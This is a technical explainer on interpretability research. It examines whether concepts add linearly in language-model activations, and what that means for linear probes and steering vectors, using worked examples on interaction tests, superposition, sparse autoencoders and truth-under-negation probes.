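# How Far Concepts Add in Activation Space: Evidence for Steering and Monitoring Language Models

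## What it means for concepts to add, and how to test it

Activation steering changes a language model's internal numbers while it writes, for example to make its answers less toxic. Linear probing measures those numbers, for example to flag a harmful request. Both techniques rely on the assumption that the model's internal state is a sum to which each concept in the text (anger, French, weddings) contributes its own fixed piece. If that is right, an engineer can add the piece for one concept without disturbing the others, and can measure one piece without knowing which others are present. This assumption has worked often enough to become standard, but it combines claims that can hold or fail separately.

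### Activations, probes and steering vectors

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model has a vector of numbers for each token position, called an activation. In GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, each activation has 1,600 numbers. In a transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, each layer adds its output to the activation it receives. The running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model scores each token in its vocabulary by taking the dot product of this total with a stored vector for that token, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

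Although the running total and the final multiplication are linear steps, each layer rescales its input, mixes in information from other positions and applies non-linear functions. Nothing in this design forces concepts to combine by addition, so whether they do has to be measured.

A concept direction is a direction in the space of activations along which researchers think a concept varies. One way to look for such a direction is to train a linear probe, a classifier that scores an activation h as

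w·h + b

where w is a list of weights, one per coordinate, and b is a constant. With the usual training method the score is the probe's estimate of the log-odds that the concept is present, that is, the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of its absence. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted such classifiers to each layer of image-recognition networks and compared them to thermometers, since they take a reading without changing the network. In one network, ResNet-50, the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block.

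Steering intervenes where probing only measures. It replaces the activation h with

h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α sets its strength. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, got their vectors by subtraction. They ran a model on the prompt "Love" and on the prompt "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer, took the difference, and added a multiple of it while the model continued some other text. A vector for weddings, added at the best layer of GPT-2-XL, brought wedding talk into more than 90% of completions, against about 2% without it.

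With a single pair of prompts, the vector also reflects incidental details of wording. Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, therefore averaged the differences over many positive and negative examples. This is still the usual method, and it gives the difference in means, which is the average activation with the concept present minus the average with it absent. Zou and colleagues (2023) named the wider programme of finding and editing such directions "representation engineering". Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, treats that name and "activation engineering" as synonyms.

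The recipe relies on the assumption that concepts add. If activations are sums of concept vectors, and the other concepts are equally common in both groups of examples, the subtraction cancels everything except the target concept's vector. If a concept's contribution changes with context, the subtraction still gives a vector, but that vector is an average over the contexts in the sample and may fit none of them well.

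### Where the additive picture came from

The idea that concepts add is older than large language models. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues studied vectors that a small network had learned for single words, and found that "king" minus "queen" came close to "man" minus "woman". Adding one vector seemed to change a word from male to female, whatever else the word meant. But the pattern was less general than its fame suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) reports that GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one test and fewer than 30% in a larger one.

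In 2022 Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic applied the idea inside neural networks. In their account, every feature has a direction, and a network represents several active features as the sum of their directions, each multiplied by how active its feature is. This claim became known as the linear representation hypothesis. Lee and colleagues counted two new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

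The meaning of the phrase was less settled. Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), conceded that the original wording had conflated the claim that each feature is one-dimensional with the claim that features behave linearly, meaning that they combine by addition and grow by scaling. He thought the second claim was more fundamental. He left open whether to add a further criterion, that a linear function can recover a feature's strength.

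In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) found that people used "linear representation" in three ways. A concept could be the direction in which all pairs like king and queen differ, something a linear probe can measure, or something a steering vector can change while leaving other concepts alone. They proved links between the three. If the stored output vectors for such word pairs all differ in the same direction, then the log-odds of one word of a pair over the other is a linear function of the final activation. Under further conditions, a matching vector shifts the target concept without changing the probability of any concept that can vary independently of it. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) offered a reason why training should produce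 parallel differences. In their simplified model of next-word prediction, parallel differences follow when the log-odds of a concept do not depend on the other concepts, and gradient descent, the standard training procedure, pushes towards them even when that condition fails.

These are theorems about the last layer, as Lee and colleagues point out, whereas probes and steering vectors tend to work best in the middle layers. The survey also distinguishes the formation of a representation (whether a linear function can recover the concept from the activation) from its use (whether the model's output depends on it), and recommends specifying the model, layer, concept and dataset for any claim. The choice of concept matters. In one of the survey's examples, linear probes on a network that had learned the board game Othello distinguished black stones from white with only 62–75% accuracy, while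 probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99%. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) uses a more abstract argument to reach a similar conclusion, that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses.

Practical work has mostly relied on all of these assumptions at once. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, attributes the success of probes and steering to the assumption that properties can be changed independently, without complicated entanglement.

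### Encoding, readout and effect

For steering and monitoring it helps to split the assumption into three claims.

Additive encoding is a claim about storage. The activation equals a baseline plus one fixed vector for each concept present, scaled by the concept's strength:

h = μ + z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + …

Here μ is the baseline, the a's are the concepts' vectors and the z's are their strengths. Additive readout means that a fixed linear score recovers z₁ correctly whatever the other z's are. Additive effect means that several interventions together change the model's output by the sum of the changes each makes alone.

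Even when concepts are stored by addition, a decoder may be unable to recover them. Suppose three concepts have vectors of equal length that lie in a plane at 120° to one another. The vectors sum to zero, so no decoder can distinguish an activation with all three concepts from one with none. A linear decoder can also fail where a non-linear one would succeed. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proves that if encoding is additive and at most k of m possible concepts are active at once, a non-linear decoder can recover them all from a number of dimensions that grows like k·log(m/k), while a linear decoder needs a number that grows almost like k² times the same logarithm. The linear decoder needs more dimensions because of interference, which is the unwanted contribution one concept makes to another's score when their directions overlap. Interference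 can occur even when the concepts do not interact.

A linear probe's success does not show that a concept is encoded additively either. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) describes a toy code with a separate neuron for every combination of colour and shape, such as red circle or blue square. A linear probe for "red" works perfectly on this code because it only has to sum the neurons for red things. Yet the code does not represent a red circle as a vector for red plus a vector for circle. A probe is linear in the activation by design, whatever the encoding. On the same code, a linear probe could also detect the conjunction "red circle", which is not additive, by putting all its weight on the red-circle neuron.

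A direction that predicts a trait can fail to change it, in practice as well as in principle. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) compares two probes in the same layer of one model, one for risk calibration and one for eagerness to use tools. They predicted their traits almost equally well (R² of 0.795 and 0.792), and their vectors had similar lengths. The tool-use vector shifted behaviour in the intended direction with an effect size of 0.39, but the risk vector's effect size was 0.00 at best, so its direction correlated with the trait without causing it.

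One such pair could be due to chance, but broader comparisons agree. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) searches along a continuous family of directions, holding the side effect on unrelated text constant so that no direction scores better just by disturbing the model more. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for probing differed from the best direction for steering in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) points to a likely reason. When its probes were restricted to directions that later layers respond to strongly, they steered much better, while their median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Ordinary probes evidently get some of their accuracy from directions that the rest of the network hardly uses.

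For two directions to have an additive effect, each must drive behaviour on its own, and applying both together must produce the sum of their separate effects. The second condition is harder to meet because the non-linear layers between the intervention and the output can change how the effects combine.

### The two-by-two test

The same four measurements can test both additive encoding and additive effect. Take two concepts or interventions, A and B, and record the result with neither, with A only, with B only, and with both. Then

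interaction = both − A only − B only + neither

If A and B add, their joint effect (both minus neither) equals the effect of A plus the effect of B, so the interaction, both − A alone − B alone + neither, is zero. "Neither" is added back because each single result includes the baseline, so subtracting the two results removes the baseline twice, while "both" includes it only once. *Predicting Unseen Scientific Interactions* (Gijsen, Seiler and Ritter, 2026) uses this contrast for cells in which experimenters have altered the activity of two genes, with unaltered cells as the "neither" condition. The results can be numbers, such as a refusal rate, or vectors, such as activations, in which case the interaction is also a vector.

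Suppose the activation for "walk" used as a verb contains something common to every use of "walk" and something common to all verbs. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) defines the interaction as whatever else in the activation is specific to "walk" as a verb. It tests its measurement of the interaction on artificial languages in which the experimenters can set the interaction's strength, including to zero.

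Shu (2026), in *Shared relations, specific choices*, applied the test to real models: GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, all small by current standards. The prompts gave colours to two people, along the lines of "Lina is red and Niko is blue", and then asked about one of them. Writing a and b for the two colours, each coded as +1 or −1, Shu split the activation into

h = μ + aA + bB + abI

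A and B are the separate contributions of the two colours. The product ab is +1 when the colours match and −1 when they differ, so I is the part of the activation that separates matching pairs from differing ones. The interaction share is the squared length of I divided by the sum of the squared lengths of A, B and I. In the output of the attention component at a middle layer, the share was 49% in GPT-2, 82% in Qwen and 65% in Llama. In early layers, it was between 9% and 22%.

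Activations for other material in the same models were much closer to additive. For two factors of grammatical number, the share stayed below 10% at every depth Shu sampled. When the facts concerned both colours and shapes, two colours or two shapes interacted strongly, with shares of 41–59%, but a colour and a shape hardly interacted (about 1% or less). Whether activations are additive therefore depends on which concepts are paired, even within one layer of one model. The strongest departures here occur where the task requires the model to keep track of who has what.

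A linear probe can miss such an interaction completely. The interaction in its score is w·D, where D is the interaction vector in the activations, and this is zero whenever w is perpendicular to D. This happens in Olah's colour-and-shape code. The probe for "red" scores red circle, red square, blue circle and blue square as 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the interaction in its score is 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0. Yet by Shu's measure, the interaction accounts for a third of the variation in the activations. If a concept's score stays the same in every combination, that is good evidence that the probe works across combinations, but rather weak evidence that the encoding is additive.

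Additivity in behaviour can be tested the same way, using outputs instead of activations. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) examines how models tailor their answers to hints about a user's race, age or other traits. When a prompt contained two hints, the answers shifted by 28–38% less than the sum of the shifts from each hint alone. The activations were closer to additive. For race and age in one model, a combination of the two single-hint directions matched the vector for the mixed hint with a fit of 0.704, compared with 0.374 and 0.292 for the individual directions. That fit still leaves room for interaction in the activations, so the comparison does not show where the shortfall in behaviour arises, but it does show that measurements of activations and of behaviour cannot replace each other.

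### Interaction depends on the output scale

The behavioural version of the test can be misleading. Suppose a model's log-odds of refusing a request are −4, and each of two steering vectors raises them by 3.

| Condition | Log-odds of refusal | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Neither vector | −4 | 0.018 |
| A only | −1 | 0.269 |
| B only | −1 | 0.269 |
| Both, as observed | 2 | 0.881 |
| Both, as addition predicts | 2 | 0.520 |

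The vectors' effects add exactly in log-odds, but the observed probability exceeds the additive prediction by 0.361, so someone who recorded only probabilities would report strong synergy. Both descriptions are correct because probability is a curved function of log-odds, steep in the middle and flat at the ends, which means equal steps in log-odds produce unequal steps in probability.

The sign of the apparent interaction can also flip when only the starting point changes. With the same model and vectors but a starting log-odds of −1, the probabilities are 0.269 with neither vector, 0.881 with either one alone and 0.993 with both. Adding the two increases in probability would predict 1.493 for both, which is impossible, so the vectors seem to interfere with each other.

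Coarser outputs make this problem worse. If the experimenter always takes the model's more likely response, the model refuses only in the last of the table's four conditions, so the two vectors appear to work only in combination.

Pharmacologists met this problem long ago, because whether two drugs "interact" depends on the scale used to measure their effects. If one drug stops half of all cells from growing, and another drug acting independently does the same, the two together stop 75%, not the 100% that adding their effects would give. Gijsen and colleagues note that this standard, called Bliss independence, becomes addition after taking the logarithm of the surviving fraction.

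There is a good case for using log-odds as the default scale for language models. By the theorem of Park and colleagues, the log-odds between two candidate words are linear in the final activation, so adding two vectors at that point shifts the log-odds by exactly the sum of their separate shifts. Real models apply a rescaling step just before the output, which is why *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes the final readout as only approximately linear. If vectors are added at an earlier layer and their effects on the log-odds still fail to add, the cause is the model's computation, not the conversion to probabilities. However, the people who deploy a model care how often it does something harmful, which is a probability. Researchers can report both, provided they state the scale on which they are claiming addition.

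One kind of interaction does not depend on the choice of scale. Suppose A makes refusal more likely on its own but less likely when B is present. Any rescaling that preserves order keeps this reversal, so no such rescaling can make the effects of A and B add.

### What a fair test needs

Besides a stated output scale, a fair test has to control the total length of the vectors and measure a noise floor.

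Two vectors together usually push the activation further than one. If u and v each have length 8 and are at right angles, u + v has length 11.3. A surprising result with both vectors may therefore come from the size of the push and have little to do with the particular concepts paired. One remedy is to add a condition in which u alone, or a random vector, is scaled to length 11.3. Shu's experiments include a control of this type, with random vectors of equal length. Shrinking the sum back to length 8 cuts each component to 5.7, so the combined condition no longer contains the doses that the experimenter measured separately, and the two-by-two formula no longer applies.

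*LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) studied audits of how language models treat people with several marginalised identities. Such audits often report an interaction when the combined group lies further from a reference point than the group for either identity alone. By the same geometry, this can happen even when the effects only add. For example, a model might rate a persona three points higher on anxiety if the persona is a woman, and four points higher on depression if the persona is Muslim. If these effects add, a Muslim woman is five points from the reference, since 3, 4 and 5 are the sides of a right triangle. She is further from it than either single-identity group, although there is no interaction.

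Two shifts u and v can produce a combined shift longer than either one just by adding. The squared length of u + v is |u|² + |v|² + 2u·v, which exceeds the larger of the two squared lengths whenever the smaller one plus 2u·v is positive. For shifts of equal length, this means any angle below 120°. Unrelated directions in a space of many dimensions tend to be close to perpendicular, so the combined shift should usually be longer even when nothing interacts. In synthetic data that Rahul and colleagues built to contain no interaction, between 75% and 90% of combined groups lay further out than either of their parts. The criterion can also miss a real interaction when two shifts point in opposing directions, because they nearly cancel and the combined shift may stay small. Likewise, two steering vectors that together change a behaviour more than either does alone don't necessarily interact. Their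 combined effect should be compared with the sum of their separate effects.

The noise floor is needed because the two-by-two formula combines the errors of four measurements. If those errors are independent and of equal size, the interaction has twice the standard error of a single measurement, while a plain difference between two conditions has about 1.4 times. Estimating the interaction as precisely as the difference therefore takes twice as many samples per condition. With vectors, noise alone also gives the interaction a positive length, because a length cannot be negative, so a raw share of 5% might reflect noise or a real interaction. Running the whole calculation on data without interaction shows how large a share noise alone produces.

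The results depend heavily on how one makes those data. Shuffling the identity labels among the personas, the obvious method, removes the separate effects along with the interaction, so the test then detects only whether identity matters at all. Tested this way on 150 datasets with no interaction, the further-than-either-part criterion flagged an average of 66.1 of 738 groups. Rahul and colleagues instead fitted a model containing only separate effects, kept its predictions, and randomly flipped the signs of the residuals. Against that null, the same criterion flagged an average of 0.03 groups. Their own measure, a group's distance from the additive prediction, flagged 0.09 and recovered 84% of the interactions they had planted, compared with 32% for the old criterion. When answers were rounded to a questionnaire's four or five options, their measure raised at least one false flag in 20%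 of datasets, because rounding creates real departures from addition on the answer scale.

In their audit of 13 open models, the calibrated test flagged 3.0% of the groups and the older criterion flagged 7.1%, with only about nine groups per model flagged by both. The groups that the calibrated test flagged were not just noise, since combinations of gender identity and sexual orientation interacted in every model. The study fitted an additive model to six attributes at once, and the same approach of measuring what a fitted sum leaves unexplained extends to the many features inside a network.

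## Overlap between concept directions

In a space of d dimensions, at most d directions can all be at right angles to one another. GPT-2-XL's activations have 1,600 dimensions, and the model presumably represents far more than 1,600 concepts. If each concept has its own direction, some directions must overlap, meaning the cosine of the angle between them is not zero. Elhage and colleagues (2022) called this superposition.

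Superposition causes less interference between concepts than one might expect. Two random directions in 1,600 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.025 (one over the square root of 1,600), and the number of directions that fit into a space with small overlaps grows exponentially with its dimension. Most concepts are also absent from most text, so few of the overlapping directions are in use at once. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data, and these networks stored more features than they had dimensions once each feature was rare enough.

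### Interference without interaction

Suppose that encoding is perfectly additive and that every concept's vector has length 1. Leaving out the baseline, a probe along the target concept's vector a₁ gives the score

a₁·h = z₁ + z₂(a₁·a₂) + z₃(a₁·a₃) + …

The first term is the target's strength, which the probe is meant to measure, and the rest is interference. Suppose 20 other concepts are active at strength 5, each with a cosine of 0.1 to the target and a random sign. Each one adds or subtracts 0.5, so the total error has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √20, or about 2.2. If the target also has strength 5 when present, a probe with its threshold halfway, at 2.5, is wrong 13% of the time. With cosines of 0.025, the standard deviation would be 0.56 and the probe would almost never be wrong. But if all 20 overlaps were 0.1 and positive, the interference would be 10, twice the target's contribution.

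These effects of overlap involve no interaction between concepts. The score is 5 with the target alone, 0.5 with one of the other concepts alone, 5.5 with both and 0 with neither, so the two-by-two test gives 5.5 − 5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0. If a monitor raises false alarms when a prompt mixes many topics, the concepts it reads may therefore still add perfectly.

### Corrections for overlap

Because interference is a weighted sum of the other concepts' strengths, a better linear probe can cancel it. An engineer who has labels for all the concepts can regress the activations on all of them together to estimate each concept's vector with the others held fixed. The engineer can then choose probe weights perpendicular to every vector except the target's. In the example, suppose the 20 other vectors are perpendicular to one another. Removing the target's component along each of them takes away 20 × 0.1²,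 or 20%, of its squared length. This eliminates the interference completely, and scaling the score back up amplifies unrelated noise by only about 12%. With 100 such concepts, though, the same step would remove the target's entire vector, and no linear probe could isolate the target.

A second correction needs labels only for the target. It multiplies the difference in means by the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix, which measures how much they vary in each direction with the target held fixed. Other concepts add variance along their own directions as their strengths vary, so the inverse gives those directions less weight. Suppose each of the 20 concepts switches at random between strengths 0 and 5, on top of background noise with variance 1 in every direction. The reweighted probe then responds to each of them one sixth as strongly as before, relative to its response to the target.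 However, a concept that rarely appears in the training data adds little variance, so its overlap goes largely uncorrected.

Park and colleagues instead changed how to measure the angles. Lengths and angles are calculated using an inner product, a rule that turns two vectors into a number. The usual rule is the dot product. Their "causal inner product" makes any two concepts that can vary independently perpendicular. Under their assumptions, the inverse covariance of the model's output vectors for its vocabulary defines such an inner product. In effect, this stretches the space before measuring angles. In a space with d dimensions, a suitable stretch can make up to d directions perpendicular, provided none is a combination of the others, but no stretch can do this for more than d. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*,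 give a simple example in two dimensions, where three concepts that vary independently cannot all be perpendicular under any inner product.

These corrections do not remove a true interaction, because they are all linear. Let D be the interaction vector from the two-by-two test. An invertible stretch of the space cannot turn a non-zero D into zero. A regression with one term per concept has no term for D, so D stays in the residuals. A probe perpendicular to D is unaffected by it, but 100 concepts form 4,950 pairs. If every pair had its own interaction vector, there would generally be no direction in a 1,600-dimensional space perpendicular to all of them.

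### Overlap between concepts that occur together

Two directions can overlap heavily without causing any trouble if their concepts never appear in the same text. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, built a measure around this point. They worked with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that learn to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few at a time. An SAE's encoder computes how strongly each feature is active, and its decoder adds up the features' directions, each multiplied by its strength. For two features with unit directions dᵢ and dⱼ and strengths zᵢ and zⱼ, the "effective interference" is

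Iᵢⱼ = (dᵢ·dⱼ) × average of zᵢzⱼ

The average of the product depends on how often both features are active together and how strong they are then. For example, one pair might have a cosine of 0.5 and be active together in one activation out of 10,000, while another has a cosine of 0.05 and is active together in one out of ten. If their strengths are similar, the first pair has ten times the overlap but a hundredth of the effective interference.

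Costa and Tolooshams trained four types of SAE on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model with 768 numbers per activation. Each SAE had 16,384 features, with about 40 active at a time. Over training, the total overlap among the directions rose, while effective interference fell from its peak. Their mathematical analysis offers a possible explanation. In the simplest design, where the encoder and decoder share the same directions, a small training step on an activation with two active features tends to push the directions of those features apart. Features that are never active together are not pushed apart in this way.

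In SAEs with separate encoder directions, features that were often active together kept a positive overlap in the decoder, but each feature's encoder direction became nearly perpendicular to the decoder directions of the features it was often active with. These SAEs also reconstructed the activations better, with unexplained variance falling from 11.8% to 8.3% in one type. The overlaps were large enough that the terms they contributed added up to 40–50% of the squared length of the reconstructed activations, or 15–25% after positive and negative terms cancelled. A feature can therefore have one good direction for writing it into the activations and another for reading it from them, which may partly explain why the best steering and probing directions for a concept differ.

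When the encoder had to use the decoder's directions but could learn a constant for each feature, those constants closely matched the negative of the average interference. A constant cannot correct for how interference varies with the mix of features in each input. The constant b in an ordinary linear probe has the same limitation, so a probe fitted on one mix of topics can be inaccurate on another, even if the model encodes concepts additively.

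*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes a similar pattern in a network's weights. The residual stream that connects features has far fewer dimensions than there are features, so two features that are never active together can still have a large effective weight between them. Judging interference by those weights, or by angles alone, would overestimate it.

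Effective interference cannot show whether concepts interact, because an SAE rebuilds every activation as a sum by design. The measure also depends on which features the SAE learns. When Costa and Tolooshams retrained one type of SAE with a different random start and data order, only about 9% of its features had a close counterpart (a cosine similarity above 0.9) in the other run.

### How much do individual neurons mix?

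Much of the early evidence for superposition came from neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as one in an image-recognition network that activated for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In a transformer, the neurons are the hidden units of each layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of the layer that processes each position separately. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains that each such neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream. The neuron works like a steering vector that the model switches on and off.

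*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that researchers misread the early evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, retrained InceptionV1, the image network behind several famous examples, with ordinary improvements to its architecture. Almost none of the original network's last-layer neurons were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were in the new version, which had the same size and training data. This is evidence against the idea that the network mixed concepts because it lacked room. For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately, and that roughly another 7% have two related functions. These figures come from preliminary audits and depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what qualifies as one function.

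A neuron that fires on unrelated inputs may still contribute the same thing each time. In Llama-3.1-8B, one neuron adds the name "John" both when a prompt asks about a password cracker (John the Ripper) and when it asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) judged neurons by what they contribute and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as those SAEs learn.

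In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialised blocks of one Qwen model, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one dominant role, but some mixed unrelated roles. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models, allowing the same rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Interference grows with the number of directions in use, so larger models may not have less of it, although they also have wider residual streams to spread the directions over.

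Even if every neuron had only one function, directions in the residual stream would still overlap. GPT-2-XL has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons, so 307,200 neurons write to the same 1,600 dimensions. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects compression in the residual stream but not in the neurons. The work on neurons gives good reason to doubt that models mix concepts arbitrarily, but steering vectors and probes usually operate on the residual stream, where concepts could still interfere even if each neuron had only one function.

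### Concepts with more than one dimension

Some overlap between concept directions reflects related meanings. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2025) found that in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the activations for the seven days of the week lie around a circle, in order. If the circle were perfect and the days evenly spaced, neighbouring days would be 51° apart and have a cosine of 0.62. That would be a severe overlap for unrelated concepts, but here it reflects how close the days are in the week.

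No single direction captures the weekday. A probe along Monday's direction scores Monday at 1, but gives Tuesday and Sunday the same 0.62, and Thursday and Friday the same −0.90. It can detect Monday but cannot identify which other day is present. Steering has a similar problem. The shift from Monday to Tuesday is nearly opposite to the shift from Thursday to Friday (154° apart), and the seven next-day shifts sum to zero. A "one day later" vector built from all seven days using the difference in means would therefore be zero.

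Encoding can still be additive when the weekdays form a circle. The weekday's contribution is then a point in a plane instead of a multiple of one vector, but it can be added to the contributions of language, tone and everything else, and a probe with two outputs can read it. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026), a note critical of linear assumptions, treats such rings as richer structure that a linear function can still decode. The 2024 update in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread likewise argues that most interpretability work could adapt to multi-dimensional features with little change, whereas a failure of addition would force researchers to start again.

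### The cylindrical account of unstable steering

The same steering vector can work on one prompt and fail on another. Gao and colleagues attribute this to overlap between concept directions. Under their Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis, concepts are still fixed directions that add, but independent concepts need not be perpendicular.

For a single prompt, let r be the activation that produces the model's ordinary answer, and r_c the activation that produces a fluent answer expressing the target concept. The difference r_c − r is the prompt's "central axis", the ideal change to r for that prompt. Because the two answers differ in many ways, this difference is a sum of many concept vectors. Each vector has a part along the axis and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular parts must sum to zero because the total lies along the axis.

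There may be many perpendicular dimensions, so Gao and colleagues summarise them with two. One is the perpendicular part of the target concept, and the other is the main direction in which the remaining concepts' perpendicular parts vary. Together they span the "normal plane". A steering vector averaged over many prompts deviates from the axis of any particular prompt, and part of that deviation lies in this plane. If that part contains more of the target than of all the competing concepts combined, it falls in a "sensitive sector" of the plane and helps the target concept appear. Otherwise, it delays or suppresses the concept.

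Once the axis is known, a projection gives the size of the miss, but the sector can't be predicted this way. With more than d concepts, different mixtures can produce the same axis. For example, adding equal amounts of three vectors at 120° to one another changes the mixture but not the axis. These mixtures can place the sensitive sector on opposite sides, so knowing both the axis and the steering vector is not enough to tell whether the miss would help.

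Gao and colleagues tested these ideas with 100 concepts from text, code and mathematics on Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-2-7B-Chat, and later on the larger Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. When they shrank the part of the steering vector perpendicular to each prompt's axis, the concept appeared only at higher steering strengths, and the output also took longer to break down. Prompts with similar axes did not need similar strengths (correlation −0.034 in Gemma), as expected if the axis does not determine the sector.

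They also mapped the cylinder directly, by optimising steering vectors of 20 different lengths for each prompt. Three dimensions captured 95% of the variation among these vectors. The method partly produced this figure, because every optimisation started from a multiple of the same difference vector, so a comparison with randomly oriented cylinders is more informative. The average loss, a measure of how far the model was from producing the target answer, varied by 0.51 around the optimised cylinders and by 0.07 around the random ones. The angle therefore affected the loss, but much less than position along the axis, where the loss varied by 6.05.

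These results are consistent with both overlap and interaction. Shrinking the perpendicular part also shortens the whole vector, and a weaker push would delay both the concept and the breakdown under almost any theory. The lack of correlation between similar prompts would also appear if later layers processed the same push differently in different contexts, or if the measurements were noisy. Isolating overlap as the cause would require varying the overlap between known concepts while holding the vector's length fixed, and none of the tests does this.

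If encoding is additive and a linear score w·h determines the behaviour, adding αv changes the score by α(w·v) on every prompt. Overlap affects the size of that change but cannot make it vary between prompts. Prompts with different starting scores would still cross a threshold at different steering strengths, which could explain some of the scatter that Gao and colleagues measured. But adding the same vector can raise the score on one prompt and lower it on another only if something after the intervention is non-linear, and in that case even perpendicular directions can affect each other.

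Gao and colleagues' own formula contains such a non-linearity. They model steerability, the gain in success rate per unit of vector length, as proportional to

sinᵐθ cosⁿθ

where θ is the angle between the steering vector and the prompt's axis, and m and n are positive. The cosine stands for the push along the axis and the sine for the push in the plane. Since the two are multiplied, neither has any effect without the other, which is an interaction by the two-by-two test. The formula also implies that a perfectly aligned vector does nothing, although the hypothesis starts from the idea that a push along the axis is enough.

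Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, varied overlap only in artificial activations, which they built by adding a known target direction to a random selection of other features. They then computed a signal-to-noise ratio, defined as the squared length of the difference in means divided by the spread within the two groups. This ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how well the difference in means recovered the true direction, but was uncorrelated with the largest overlap between features (−0.01). Across six real models and 38 datasets, the ratio correlated with steerability at 0.76. In the artificial data, the other features were equally distributed in both groups, so their contributions tended to cancel in the difference in means, whatever their angles. In real data, where concepts often occur together, the cancellation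 can fail and leave other concepts in the steering vector. That can explain why some datasets give better vectors than others, but not why one vector works on some prompts and not on others.

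## Concepts that are encoded differently depending on context

When concepts add, a change of context shifts all of a linear probe's scores by the same amount. For example, the margin between the scores of a true sentence and a false one should be the same in English and French, however much the directions for truth and language overlap. With truth probes, however, this margin changes when the sentences contain the word "not".

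### Truth and negation

Suppose a model reads a sentence that is true or false, and affirmative ("Paris is in France") or negated ("Paris is not in France"). Write its activation at the end of the sentence as

h = μ + τ·t_G + τp·t_P

where τ is +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is a general truth direction. The vector t_P also separates true from false, but with opposite signs in affirmative and negated sentences. Since its coefficient is the product of τ and p, this term is an interaction, and the two-by-two test gives 4t_P instead of zero. The word "not" may also contribute a vector of its own, but that would shift all negated sentences equally and change none of the gaps between true and false.

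Let t_G and t_P be perpendicular, with lengths 1 and 1.5. A difference-in-means probe trained only on affirmative sentences points along t_G + t_P. If the training data contain equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences, the t_P terms cancel and the probe points along t_G.

| Sentence | Activation minus baseline | Score, affirmative training only | Score, balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|
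| Paris is in France (true) | t_G + t_P | +3.25 | +1 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | −t_G − t_P | −3.25 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan (true) | t_G − t_P | −1.25 | +1 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | −t_G + t_P | +1.25 | −1 |

The probe trained on affirmative sentences classifies all of them correctly but gets every negated sentence wrong. In general, it gives true affirmative sentences a score of |t_G|² + |t_P|² and true negated ones a score of |t_G|² − |t_P|², so it misclassifies negated sentences whenever t_P is longer than t_G. The balanced probe classifies all four sentences correctly, though with a smaller margin for noise.

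The product τp is +1 when the sentence mentions Paris with France and −1 when it mentions Paris with Japan, with or without the "not". The same activations are therefore perfectly additive when described in terms of truth and matching (whether the city and country belong together) instead of truth and negation. Whether an encoding is additive always depends on the concepts used to describe it, and the concepts a model encodes may differ from those a probe's designer has in mind.

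### The evidence from truth probes

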